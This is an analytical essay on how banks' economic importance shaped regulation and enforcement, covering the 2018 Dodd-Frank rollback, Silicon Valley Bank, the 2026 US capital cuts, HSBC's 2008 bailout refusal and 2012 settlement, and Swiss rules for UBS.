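Under Dodd-Frank, any bank with more than $50 billion in assets automatically came under "enhanced supervision" by the Federal Reserve, which included regular stress tests and stricter rules on holding assets that a bank can sell quickly. In May 2018 President Trump signed a law that raised this threshold to $250 billion. Banks with $50 billion to $100 billion were freed from enhanced supervision, and the Fed could decide how to treat those with $100 billion to $250 billion. The law also eased mortgage and reporting rules for small banks. In 2019 and 2020 regulators narrowed the range of trades and fund investments that the Volcker rule restricted.

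Fifty Democrats in Congress voted for the 2018 law, 33 of them in the House. The largest banks gained much less from it than regional and small banks did. A broader Republican bill that would also have loosened supervision of the largest banks had passed the House in 2017, but Senate Democrats were able to block it. The largest banks' smaller gains count against the simplest version of the claim about economic importance, under which the banks with the greatest weight in the national economy should have gained the most.

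Roberts (2025) argues in *Local Dependence* that what mattered was the banks' importance to local economies. A regional bank cannot credibly threaten to leave the United States, but it can cut lending in a city or sell itself to a larger bank that would close its headquarters. Regions Bank was the largest private employer in the Birmingham area of Alabama when the law passed. Roberts also cites research that banks under enhanced supervision contributed less to risk in the financial system but lent less to small businesses in poorer areas. Members of Congress therefore had some reason to think the rules were reducing credit in their districts.

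To test this, Roberts measured the share of each House district's deposits held by banks of different sizes, as a stand-in for lending. Democrats whose districts relied heavily on small banks were more likely to vote for the law, even after allowing for ideology and whether they had received bank donations. Donations predicted a yes vote only where many people worked at the headquarters of a regional bank. Roberts argues that this is because representatives could already see small banks disappearing, while the threat to regional headquarters was uncertain, so lobbyists had to persuade them it was real. No bank with more than $50 billion in assets had accepted a takeover between 2010 and 2018.

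Members of the Congressional Black Caucus, most of whom hold safe seats and have left-wing voting records, were unusually likely to support the law. Critics had attributed the caucus's earlier votes for deregulation to bank money. Roberts found that members from low-income districts were more likely to vote yes, which fits the concern about credit for poorer borrowers. The separate effect of reliance on regional banks was not statistically significant.

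Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Among Democrats near the middle of the party, almost every yes vote came from a district that relied more than average on either small or regional banks. But if the two kinds of reliance were unrelated, three-quarters of all districts would meet this test by chance. Stronger evidence is that most of these yes voters represented districts in the top fifth on at least one of the two measures, compared with about 36% expected by chance. Small banks had also been merging for decades before Dodd-Frank, so the act cannot be the only reason they were disappearing.

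Roberts's interviews with Senate staff, which are still at an early stage, are consistent with the votes. One staff member said that support for the law was "always more about the economic significance of the bank" to the senator's area. Lobbyists brought local bank executives to meetings, where they said that regulation was hampering growth. In 2015 the heads of three regional banks in Ohio wrote to Sherrod Brown, who had sponsored the failed cap on bank size, and mentioned how many people they employed in the state. Brown still voted against the 2018 law. Within a year of the law, BB&T and SunTrust, two of the largest regional banks, agreed to merge into Truist and move to Charlotte, so Atlanta lost SunTrust's head office despite the relief.

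### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023, as Roberts recounts, they tried to withdraw $42 billion, and the bank ended the day about $1 billion short. Signature Bank failed three days later and First Republic in May. These were the three largest American bank failures after Washington Mutual's in 2008.

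Michael Barr, whom President Biden had appointed as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's review and published it in April 2023. He first blamed the bank's managers for failing to control basic risks. He also concluded that the Fed's supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had done too little about those they found. He attributed this partly to the Fed having carried out the 2018 law in a way that lowered standards and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive.

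Roberts goes further, suggesting that the original Dodd-Frank rules would probably have prevented all three failures. That is hard to establish, partly because Signature and First Republic did not have the holding companies through which the Fed applied its enhanced supervision. The argument therefore assumes that panic from Silicon Valley Bank caused them to fail. The Fed's stress tests in those years also assumed that interest rates would stay low in a crisis, so they might have missed Silicon Valley Bank's main weakness. Still, stricter rules on liquid assets would have made a run easier to survive. Congress had decided in 2018 that banks of this size did not automatically need the strictest supervision. In 2023 the government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared that the panic would spread.

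Some people at the Fed do not accept Barr's account. Michelle Bowman, who took over the supervision post in 2025, said that a third-party analysis of the failure was being prepared, according to American Banker's *Bowman says capital changes will fuel small-business lending*.

### From a 19% increase to a 4.8% cut

After 2008, bank supervisors from the major economies agreed on international capital standards called Basel III. American regulators had adopted most of them by 2023. In July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, Barr proposed rules to adopt the rest for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The proposal would have raised requirements for Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), the strictest class of bank capital, which consists mainly of shareholders' equity. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives an average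 increase of 16% for the affected companies. For the largest banks, the increase was about 19%, according to Banking Dive.

These are percentages of the existing requirement, so an increase of 19% would turn a requirement of 10% into one of 11.9%. A simplified bank with $10 of owners' money and a requirement of 10% of its loans can lend $100. Under the higher requirement, it could keep $1.90 of profit that it would otherwise have paid to shareholders and go on lending $100, or it could pay out the profit and cut its loans to $84. Banks can still lend or invest the capital they are required to have. A higher requirement reduces lending if banks prefer to shrink instead of finding more capital, or if they charge more for loans because shareholders expect higher returns than the bank's lenders do.

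The banks campaigned mainly on the possible loss of lending. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), an article from a think tank that supports the cuts, mentions more than 350 comment letters and a coordinated industry campaign, with warnings that loans would move out of the regulated banking system. The Reuters journalist Pete Schroeder called the campaign unprecedented and reported that it won over many lawmakers and divided the regulators. In September 2024 Barr offered a milder version that would have raised the largest banks' requirements by 9%. The regulators had not adopted it when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Barr soon gave up the supervision post but stayed on the Fed's board.

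Bowman began with the leverage rule, which makes the largest banks hold capital against all their assets, no matter how safe. The Fed relaxed it in November 2025. In a dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr objected that the change would help the largest banks expand at the expense of community and regional banks.

On 19 March 2026 the regulators replaced the 2023 plan with proposals to lower capital requirements. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) gives cuts of 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for large regional ones and 7.8% for smaller ones. The Fed's board approved the proposals by six votes to one. Barr, the dissenter, called them "unnecessary and unwise" and said the United States could have adopted the Basel standards without materially weakening its rules. In the written dissent (Federal Reserve, 2026), Barr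 estimated that the proposals, together with changes to stress tests and the leverage rule, would lower the largest banks' tier 1 requirements by 6%, or $60 billion. (Tier 1 is a slightly wider class of capital than CET1.) The Fed's own estimate, reported in American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, was $20 billion to $21 billion, but it left out the changes to stress tests and the leverage rule.

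One of the proposals would recalculate the surcharge on the eight American banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system. Under this surcharge, economic importance leads to stricter regulation, because more important banks must hold more capital. But the formula did not adjust for economic growth, so a bank that grew as fast as GDP could face a higher surcharge without becoming more important. Christopher Waller, a member of the Fed's board, argued in a Federal Reserve statement (2026) that this had made requirements far too strict. He supported adjusting for growth in future and correcting some of the past effect.

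The Fed finished its changes to the stress tests first. Each year it estimates how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary recession, and the result determines part of the bank's capital requirement. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported another vote of six to one, on 30 September 2026. The Fed will now ask the public each year to comment on the scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. The Brazilian report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline) said the Fed expected the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their total. Banks that know more about a test in advance can arrange their business to pass it, and Barr, who again voted against the changes, argued that they would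 significantly weaken the test.

The main capital rules were still not final at the start of December 2026. Bowman told a House committee on 1 December that the Fed expected to complete them soon, and Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian report on the hearing, said they should be finished before the end of the year. Bank executives and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the text.

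### The case that the first rules were too strict

Supporters of the cuts say that regulators set many of the requirements in a hurry after the crisis and have since learned which ones do little good. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed at the time of the March vote, made a moderate version of this argument in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell* (2026). He credited the reforms with making banks substantially more resilient, but thought that some parts might need adjusting after almost two decades. Bowman complained that many of the rules had limited credit, pushed business toward less-regulated firms and raised costs "without meaningfully enhancing safety and soundness". If this is right, loosening the rules is ordinary maintenance, and the banks' power isn't needed to explain it.

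The regulators also expected capital to stay well above its level before the crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). Earlier Fed figures show that common equity at the large banks in its stress tests rose from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12% by the end of 2017. A bank at 12% that reduced its capital by the full 4.8% would still have about 11.4%. Starting from early 2009 makes the increase look larger, because losses had already used up some of the banks' capital, but the difference from 2007 is still large. On this measure, the rollback has undone only a small part of the reform.

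More than 99% of American banks were already exceptionally well capitalized when Barr proposed raising capital requirements, according to an R Street Institute article. Critics of the looser rules reply that high ratios can be misleading. Silicon Valley Bank also looked well capitalized on paper, because the rules let it leave unrealized losses on its bonds out of the calculation. Barr has warned of a "race to the bottom" if other countries respond to the American cuts with their own. Kress and other specialists in bank regulation judged in their post *Courting Crisis* that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

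### Economic weight, lobbying and party

In 2026 officials openly gave lost growth as a reason for weaker rules. In a speech a week before the vote, Bowman said that excessive requirements led to "forgone economic growth, reduced job creation, and lower standards of living" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Miran (2026) argued in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Stephen I. Miran* that a burden on banks could reach "Main Street" as reduced lending. Five banking associations made much the same argument when they welcomed the proposals. Officials would talk this way if structural power were at work, but also if they had simply examined the rules and found them too costly.

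The proposals do not oblige banks to lend more. In the simplified example, a 4.8% cut in required capital would allow the bank to lend $105 instead of $100, or to lend the same as before and pay its shareholders 48 cents. Schroeder reported that the proposals would free money for dividends and share buybacks as well as lending. Bowman spoke of up to $100 billion to support small-business loans, according to American Banker. At a requirement of roughly 10%, each dollar of capital supports about ten dollars of loans, so $100 billion is plausible if banks use half of the $20 billion or so for lending, but not if they pay most of it to shareholders.

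Party and personnel explain much of the change between 2023 and 2026. The banks were about as important to the economy in 2025 as they had been in 2023, but different people were in charge. Bowman and Waller had both voted against Barr's proposal in 2023, and Trump then put Bowman in charge of supervision. R Street's article says that this changed the policy's direction "almost overnight". Barr's retreat from 19% to 9% is harder to explain this way, because it happened while Biden was still president and Barr still held the post. The likelier cause is the industry's campaign, which used both kinds of power by combining lobbying with warnings about credit.

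The largest banks have disagreed about how the surcharge formula should treat short-term borrowing from large investors, because the treatment affects which of them will save most. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had raised concerns about a change that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported. The draft rule would also make banks hold capital against 10% of the credit that they have offered but can cancel at any time, such as unused limits on credit cards. Portfolio reports that banks say this could force them to offer less credit, while regulators doubt that banks would cancel customers' credit in a crisis. It is not yet clear whether the final rule will keep this requirement.

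## HSBC: refusing British bailout money in 2008 and avoiding American prosecution in 2012

In October 2008 the American and British governments offered capital to their largest banks within days of each other, and both wanted every large bank to accept it. All nine banks the US Treasury summoned to Washington took the money. In Britain, HSBC refused. It was based in London but earned most of its profits abroad, and made more in Hong Kong than in Britain. Four years later it admitted serious breaches of American laws against money laundering, but the Justice Department did not insist on a guilty plea, after regulators had warned that a conviction might cause a financial crisis. HSBC did better both times than officials had first intended, helped in 2008 by its business abroad and in 2012 by the fear of what a conviction might do to the financial system.

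### Why both governments wanted every bank to take part

In a panic, banks welcome emergency loans and government guarantees of their debts because these let them keep borrowing. They dislike selling shares to the government because the sale reduces the value of existing shares, officials may interfere in how managers run the bank, and investors see it as a sign of weakness. If banks can choose, the healthy ones raise money privately and the government ends up with shares in only the worst. If every bank takes part, nobody can tell from the list which ones are in trouble, and the government also gains when the strong ones recover.

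*Structural power and bank bailouts* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) argued that the American government struck a better bargain with its banks than the British government did, contrary to the usual story that Britain was tough and the United States was soft. Britain's terms looked harsher. It dismissed the heads of the two banking groups it rescued, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and the merged Lloyds and HBOS, and asked for a 12% dividend. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary and a former head of Goldman Sachs, gave nine American banks $125 billion at a 5% dividend and left their chief executives in place.

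The American terms included warrants, which gave the Treasury the right to buy more shares over the next ten years at their late September 2008 price. If a share cost $30 then and later rose to $45, the right to buy one was worth $15. The nine banks' warrants brought in over $4 billion, about $3 billion of it from Wells Fargo, JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs, which had not needed the capital. The British government had no such claim on its healthy banks.

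### How Culpepper and Reinke tested the banks' power

Culpepper and Reinke compare two explanations of the bailout terms. If instrumental power decided them, healthy American banks should have done better than British ones, because they spent more on politics and had closer contacts in government. Phone logs and memoirs confirmed that American bankers were in touch with top Treasury officials much more often than British bankers were with theirs. If structural power decided the terms, the bank with the best outside option should have done best. In their account, a bank can have such an option without leaving the country, as long as it earns enough elsewhere to put up with an angry regulator.

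They chose the United States and Britain because both have liberal market economies and large international banks, so neither feature could explain a difference in outcome. They reconstructed the negotiations from documents, memoirs and interviews with senior officials, some of whom spoke anonymously. A crisis suits this method because the bargaining takes place in a few meetings over a few days. In normal times, the steady flow of political money makes other kinds of influence hard to see.

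The study also amended Lindblom's theory. Lindblom and Block had described a pressure that works automatically, because officials anticipate what investors will do. Culpepper and Reinke argued that a firm can also use its economic position deliberately. British officials wanted HSBC to join the bailout scheme and learned only during the negotiations that it would refuse, so they had not designed the scheme in anticipation of its objections.

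### The meeting of 13 October 2008

HSBC, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo were all in good health. HSBC's market value had fallen by 14% from its level before the crisis, JP Morgan's by 13% and Wells Fargo's by 7%, while large British and American banks had typically lost almost half. The three differed much more in where they did business. HSBC made only about 20% of its profits in Britain between 2005 and 2007, whereas about 75% of JP Morgan's business was American, and 95% of Wells Fargo's loans were to American borrowers even after it bought Wachovia.

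Paulson called the heads of the nine American banks on a Sunday night and met them at the Treasury the next day, along with the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the president of its New York branch and the heads of two other bank regulators. Officials had prepared talking points for any bank reluctant to take the money, including the warning that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". The chief executive of Wells Fargo asked why he was there to discuss bailing out the others. Paulson pointed to the regulators and told him to expect a call the next day declaring his bank short of capital, after which private investors would not fund it. Jamie Dimon of JP Morgan had told his board that the money was "asymmetrically bad" for the bank, but JP Morgan and Wells Fargo both accepted it.

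British officials told Culpepper and Reinke that they had no way to force HSBC to take bailout money. One government adviser recalled that the bank made clear it would go to court if they tried. According to Sir John Gieve, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, HSBC pointed to its huge deposits in the Far East and said it did not need any money. It also made a point of sending the head of its British business, instead of its chairman or chief executive, to see the chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister.

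American banks could also have gone to court, but Culpepper and Reinke argue that a bank fights its regulator only if it can withstand a hostile relationship afterwards. This is plausible, but British and American regulators may also have had different legal powers, and the interviews cannot show how much that mattered. British officials had some power, since they made Barclays raise an agreed amount of capital. A similar demand would not have achieved much at HSBC, because it could have raised the money without the state.

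Barclays looks like an exception, because it avoided state capital although it relied heavily on the British market. Culpepper and Reinke conclude that Barclays, which was also financially weak, could not have blocked a compulsory scheme by itself. After HSBC announced that it would not take part, Barclays had time to find investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. It paid them more than the government was asking, which suggests that banks were not refusing state money because of the 12% dividend. For a healthy bank, the warrants in the American bailout made its overall price about the same as that of the British one anyway.

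### France and Germany

Two countries are too few to rule out other explanations, so Culpepper and Reinke added France and Germany. Crédit Mutuel, a healthy bank that earned 94% of its income in France, resisted taking state capital, but the French government pressed it into accepting the money along with the other five major banks. In Germany, Josef Ackermann, the head of Deutsche Bank, which earned 27% of its income at home, said publicly that it would be a shame to admit needing taxpayers' money. The German scheme stayed voluntary, and only the weakest banks joined.

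| Country | Healthy bank that resisted | Share of business at home | Did all major banks take state capital? | Estimated result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wells Fargo | 95% | Yes | Gain of $8–10 billion |
| United States | JP Morgan | 75% | Yes | (same scheme) |
| France | Crédit Mutuel | 94% | Yes | Gain of $1 billion |
| Germany | Deutsche Bank | 27% | No | Loss of $55 billion |
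| Britain | HSBC | 22% | No | Loss of $14 billion |

These cases weaken several rival explanations. France's banks gave way even though its banking system was about as concentrated as Britain's, which counts against the idea that a few large banks can resist more easily together. Britain spent far more than France or Germany in proportion to GDP, which doesn't fit the idea that a smaller country might want a cheaper rescue to reassure its creditors. Lobbying doesn't fit the pattern either, because bankers and officials in France came from almost the same social circle. Britain also didn't simply lack expertise, since its negotiators included two people with careers in finance.

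The last column of the table is less convincing than the rest, because a government's losses depended mostly on how bad its worst banks were. If HSBC had joined the British bailout on American terms, Britain might have earned about the $3 billion that three healthy American banks paid for their warrants, which would have covered only part of a $14 billion loss. The theory also doesn't specify how much foreign income a bank needs before it can refuse a bailout. France's largest bank, BNP Paribas, earned only 47% of its income at home, yet Culpepper and Reinke classed its structural power as low. With so few banks, it is easy to choose a threshold afterwards that fits the results.

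### Why depending on the home market weakened banks

A bank that earns less of its profit at home has less to lose by angering its home regulator. Suppose two banks each earn 100 a year, and a hostile regulator could cut their profits at home by a quarter. The one that earns 95% of its profit at home would lose about 24, while the one that earns 20% at home would lose 5. If taking unwanted state capital would cost either bank 10, the domestic bank should take it and the international bank should refuse. The international bank can refuse without moving its headquarters or threatening to.

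This complicates the claim that economic importance holds back regulation. JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, among the most important banks in the American economy, gave way because they depended on it as much as it depended on them. HSBC was also a major bank in Britain, but its strength came from its business elsewhere. An industry's share of GDP or credit measures only how much the country depends on the industry, so predicting who will win a confrontation also requires knowing how much the industry depends on the country.

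The government's advantage was narrower than the meeting in Washington suggests. All four governments rescued their banks, because none could let the financial system collapse. Paulson was forcing the banks to accept money on generous terms, which is easier than forcing them to accept a rule that would cost them money every year. The same American banks defeated the cap on their size in 2010. Even so, Culpepper and Reinke doubt many threats to leave. Financial firms had often threatened to move if governments restricted executives' pay, but by 2014 no exodus had followed. UBS has more recently made a similar threat over Swiss capital rules.

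### Britain's capital rules and the lending threat

In the years after the rescue, British banks fought a longer battle against higher capital requirements and lost. Their capital had fallen from 5.5% of total assets in the late 1970s to about 2.5% before the crisis. When regulators proposed to raise it, the industry warned that banks would lend less and the recovery would suffer. The Institute of International Finance, an international lobby group, forecast in 2010 that a rise of two percentage points would destroy nine million jobs in the United States, Japan and the eurozone. Ministers took such warnings seriously. George Osborne, who became chancellor that year, worried about "the stability of the graveyard", meaning a financial system so safe that it did nothing useful.

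Bell and Hindmoor (2017), in *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK*, traced how this argument lost influence as Bank of England officials publicly attacked it from about 2011. Banks can lend out the capital they must hold, so the dispute centred on their complaint that shareholders' money costs more than borrowed money. Officials replied that shareholders demand a high return partly because banks have so little capital, and that borrowing is artificially cheap because lenders expect the government to rescue large banks.

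Suppose a bank has 100 of loans that earn 5 a year, and it borrows at 4%. With 3 of capital and 97 of debt, it pays 3.88 in interest and keeps 1.12, a return of 37% for its owners. With 10 of capital and 90 of debt, it keeps 1.40, a return of 14%. But a loss of 1 on the loans would wipe out a third of the owners' money with 3 of capital and a tenth with 10. Owners who run less risk should accept a lower return, and the loans have to earn 5 in either case. This example leaves out that taxes and rescues favor debt, and that raising new capital quickly can be expensive.

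According to Bell and Hindmoor, by about 2013 the banks had stopped claiming in their public submissions that higher capital requirements reduce lending. In March 2013 regulators required them to raise another £27 billion. The banks' common equity rose from 7% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2011 to more than 11% by 2015, about two points above the new international standard. In EU negotiations, Britain had also fought for the right to set stricter requirements than other member states, and in 2012 it rejected a compromise that would have limited how much stricter they could be.

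The threat lost its force because officials no longer believed it, not because the banks had become less important to the economy. In 2015, finance and related professional services still employed about 7% of British workers and produced 12% of output, and most business investment still relied on bank loans. Block's theory does not explain the change well either, because it predicts that rules loosen as an economy recovers, and Britain's rules became stricter.

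Bell and Hindmoor give two further reasons. In 2011 the government set up a Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England, with a clear duty to protect financial stability and wide independence from ministers and banks. The Bank's staff grew from 1,900 in 2009 to 3,600 in 2014, so it could produce its own research to counter the industry's. Public anger also helped, especially after a 2012 scandal over banks' manipulation of LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts around the world. Bell and Hindmoor accept that they cannot fully separate the effects of new ideas and public hostility. The scandals may have made officials more willing to believe arguments economists had been making for years.

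The banks won some concessions. HSBC and Standard Chartered, the British banks that relied least on the home market, repeated earlier threats to move abroad over a special tax on banks' borrowing. In 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, cut the tax, though he added a new one on bank profits, and called for an end to "bank bashing". His government also effectively dismissed the head of the regulator responsible for banks' conduct. The tax cut is what we would expect if banks gain influence from being able to leave, but that does not explain why the same banks failed to loosen the capital rules.

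### The money laundering settlement of 2012

HSBC's business abroad could not protect it from American prosecutors in the same way. On 11 December 2012 it agreed to pay $1.92 billion to settle several investigations. According to the Justice Department's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, at least $881 million in drug money passed through its American subsidiary, including proceeds of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. The subsidiary had put Mexico in its lowest risk category and had failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican business. HSBC companies had also processed about $660 million in payments that broke American sanctions on countries including Iran and Sudan, and some payment messages contained notes such as "do not mention our name in NY".

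HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties. It signed a deferred prosecution agreement instead of pleading guilty. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges but do not pursue them as long as the company keeps to certain terms, in this case for five years. The bank admitted the facts, replaced almost all of its senior managers and accepted outside monitoring. Prosecutors did not charge any of its executives or employees.

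This episode concerns the enforcement of existing law, so it tests the claim about weaker rules only indirectly. But if prosecutors enforce a law less strictly against economically important firms, the law is weaker for those firms in practice.

According to American Banker's *Transcript* of a Senate hearing in March 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told Senator Chuck Grassley that some institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because of warnings that prosecution could damage the national or even the world economy. He thought this had an "inhibiting influence" on the department, but said twice that he was not talking about HSBC. In May he told a House committee that his remarks had been misunderstood and that "banks are not too big to jail". He said the department would bring any case it could prove beyond reasonable doubt.

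### What the Treasury's emails show

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, accused Holder of misleading Congress. The committee never formally adopted the report, and the staff were political opponents of the administration, but the report includes internal Treasury emails that let readers check much of its account.

On a call on 4 September 2012, the head of the Justice Department's money laundering section told other agencies that the department was considering seeking a guilty plea from HSBC. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated HSBC, was on the call and was alarmed. On 10 September George Osborne, the British chancellor, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, with a copy to the Treasury secretary, warning that prosecuting a bank such as HSBC could lead to financial contagion. The next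 day the FSA described HSBC as the second most systemically important bank in the world.

If HSBC had been convicted, the American regulator that licenses national banks would have had to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the license of HSBC's American subsidiary. Without that license, the bank might have lost access to dollar payments, on which its customers around the world relied. The FSA thought that even the threat of revocation could cause a "global financial disaster".

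Senior Justice Department officials wanted to understand these consequences before deciding. On 7 November Holder and Lanny Breuer, the head of the criminal division, met HSBC's executives and offered a deferred prosecution agreement. They presented the offer as final and gave the bank a week to accept, but negotiations continued for a month. An early draft would have canceled a senior manager's entire bonus for failing a compliance review, but the final version made this only a possibility.

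The emails show that the section recommended a guilty plea, that Britain intervened, and that Holder's department then chose a milder settlement. They do not include the department's reasons, because the department gave the committee none of its internal records on the decision. The staff's conclusion that fear of a crisis was decisive is therefore an inference, though a strong one. A lack of evidence is not a convincing alternative explanation for the settlement, since HSBC had admitted the conduct.

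The Intercept's *Eric Holder's Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* (2016) treated the documents as a rebuttal of Holder's explanation for the lack of prosecutions over the financial crisis. That goes beyond the evidence, because HSBC's offenses were money laundering and sanctions violations, and fraud in the sale of mortgage securities was a different offense that was probably harder to prove.

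Breuer had defended the department's approach in a speech to New York lawyers in September 2012, while the HSBC decision was pending. He said that company lawyers and economists often told him a prosecution would cause job losses, bank failures and damage to global markets. emptywheel's *Lanny Breuer Admits That Economists Have Convinced Him Not to Indict Corporations* quotes him calling these presentations compelling "sometimes – though, let me stress, not always". Corporate Crime Reporter's *Breuer Defends Deferred Prosecutions* reports that he also argued that deferred prosecution agreements punish and deter as effectively as guilty pleas. If he was right, the department gave up little by not seeking to convict HSBC.

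David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, testified that the Treasury had told prosecutors it could not meaningfully assess the danger of prosecuting HSBC. Holder said that, as he understood it, prosecutors had not consulted experts outside government about the bank. The most urgent warnings came from British officials, who had an interest in protecting a British bank.

HSBC did not need the British government's money in 2008, but it could hardly do without an American license in 2012. It therefore had a poor outside option and asked prosecutors for leniency, but the damage that its punishment might do to everyone else protected it. This logic of too big to fail can help even a bank that depends heavily on the government confronting it.

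### Arthur Andersen and the guilty pleas of 2014

Prosecutors also had the case of Arthur Andersen in mind. The Justice Department indicted the accounting firm in 2002 for obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents about Enron, an energy company whose accounts were fraudulent. A jury convicted the firm. It gave up auditing public companies, and most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. The case became the standard example of how a criminal charge can destroy a company and harm people who did nothing wrong.

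Andersen's collapse is an imperfect guide to banks. An audit firm depends on its reputation, and clients were already leaving Andersen because of Enron. They could move to one of four large competitors, so companies could still get audits. The collapse of a bank like HSBC would do far more damage, but regulators have more control over whether a convicted bank collapses, since they decide what happens to its license.

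Two cases in 2014 showed that convicting a very large bank need not cause a crisis. In May, Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade tax and agreed to pay $2.6 billion. *Could BNP Conviction Signal the End of Too Big to Jail* (Breslow, 2014) described it as the largest bank in 20 years to plead guilty to a criminal charge. Six weeks later, BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to violating sanctions and agreed to pay $8.9 billion, more than four times HSBC's settlement. Both banks stayed in business. The FSA had said in 2012 that a guilty plea would need careful planning and coordination among regulators. The 2014 cases suggest that such planning could work, so officials may have been able to manage the risk described in the warnings about HSBC.

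An opinion article in USA Today objected that a guilty plea from a foreign bank did not make up for the many earlier cases in which prosecutors had settled for less. A preference for American banks could explain leniency toward them, but not toward HSBC, which was also foreign. In May 2015 the parent companies of JPMorgan Chase and Citibank also pleaded guilty, to conspiring to manipulate currency prices. Prosecutors more likely changed their approach because criticism of the HSBC settlement had made leniency politically damaging, and because they and regulators had learned how to convict a bank without closing it.

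A plea that leaves a bank's business intact may not be much of a punishment, however. Kwak, in *Is Credit Suisse Really in Jail?*, noted that no one would go to prison because of the bank's conviction and that its chief executive expected business as usual. The law professor Brandon Garrett counted 80 banks that settled criminal cases in 2015, up from fewer than ten in each year before 2010. But most of the increase came from a program for Swiss banks that had helped Americans evade tax, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (2016). In the full article of the same name, Garrett (2016) still found that fines were often too small to deter and that prosecutors rarely charged individuals.

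The lack of charges against individuals is the part of the HSBC case that the bank's economic importance explains least well. Convicting a manager would not have threatened the bank's license or its access to dollars. Holder told Grassley that prosecuting the people responsible has the greatest deterrent effect. Fear for the financial system can explain why the Justice Department spared HSBC a guilty plea, but there must be another reason it charged none of the bank's staff, such as the difficulty of proving what each manager knew.

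## Switzerland: Credit Suisse, UBS and a bank larger than the economy

The balance sheet of the Swiss bank UBS equals 167% of Switzerland's GDP, while the six largest American banks together reached about 63% of US GDP in 2010. No other country has a global bank so large relative to its economy, according to the *Botschaft zur Änderung des Bankengesetzes* (2026), a report to parliament by the Bundesrat (the Swiss government) on a bill that would make UBS hold much more capital. The upper house of parliament has voted to double the CET1 capital that UBS must hold against its foreign subsidiaries, which suggests that economic weight does not always hold back regulation.

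The 167% ratio of UBS's assets to Swiss GDP exaggerates how much the country depends on the bank in ordinary times. UBS earns only about a third of its revenue in Switzerland, according to its *Swiss TBTF discussion* (2026), which argues against the bill. The ratio is a better guide to the damage the bank's failure could do. A loss of 3% of UBS's assets would equal 5% of Swiss GDP, while a 3% loss at a bank with assets worth 15% of GDP would equal less than 0.5%.

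### Two rescues in fifteen years

UBS lost about 40 billion francs in the financial crisis that began in 2007. In October 2008 the government put 6 billion francs into the bank, and the Swiss National Bank (SNB), the central bank, set up a fund to take over UBS's bad assets.

Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, collapsed in March 2023 after years of losses and scandals. Customers withdrew their money so quickly that emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank fell short, partly because Credit Suisse had too little collateral ready to pledge, according to Observer's *UBS CEO Sergio Ermotti Wants Limits on Swiss Regulators' Power to Intervene* (2026). Over a weekend, the government arranged for UBS to buy the bank, with public guarantees. In April the lower house twice rejected the credits behind those guarantees, as the Federal Council (2023) acknowledged. The rejection had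 no legal effect because the government had already committed itself, but it was an early sign of politicians' anger. The takeover left Switzerland with one global bank and no domestic rival large enough to buy it in another crisis.

### Why capital against foreign subsidiaries matters

UBS's main Swiss company, the parent bank, does its own lending and trading and also owns the group's foreign subsidiaries. It holds its stakes in them as assets, and current rules require about 45 cents of CET1 for every dollar of their value. UBS can fund much of the rest by borrowing. If a subsidiary loses a dollar of value, the parent loses a dollar of CET1. Only about 45 cents of that was held against the subsidiary, so the other 55 cents or so comes out of the capital protecting the parent's own business.

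Between the third quarters of 2021 and 2022, Credit Suisse wrote off 60% of the original value of its foreign subsidiaries, and its parent bank's CET1 ratio fell from 13.4% to 9.7%. The bank could have raised money and reduced its risks by selling whole businesses abroad, but it expected this to force even larger write-downs and alarm the markets, so it sold only parts of them. Under the government's bill, a parent bank would have to subtract the full value of its foreign subsidiaries from its CET1 capital, so it could sell one at a loss without lowering its capital ratio.

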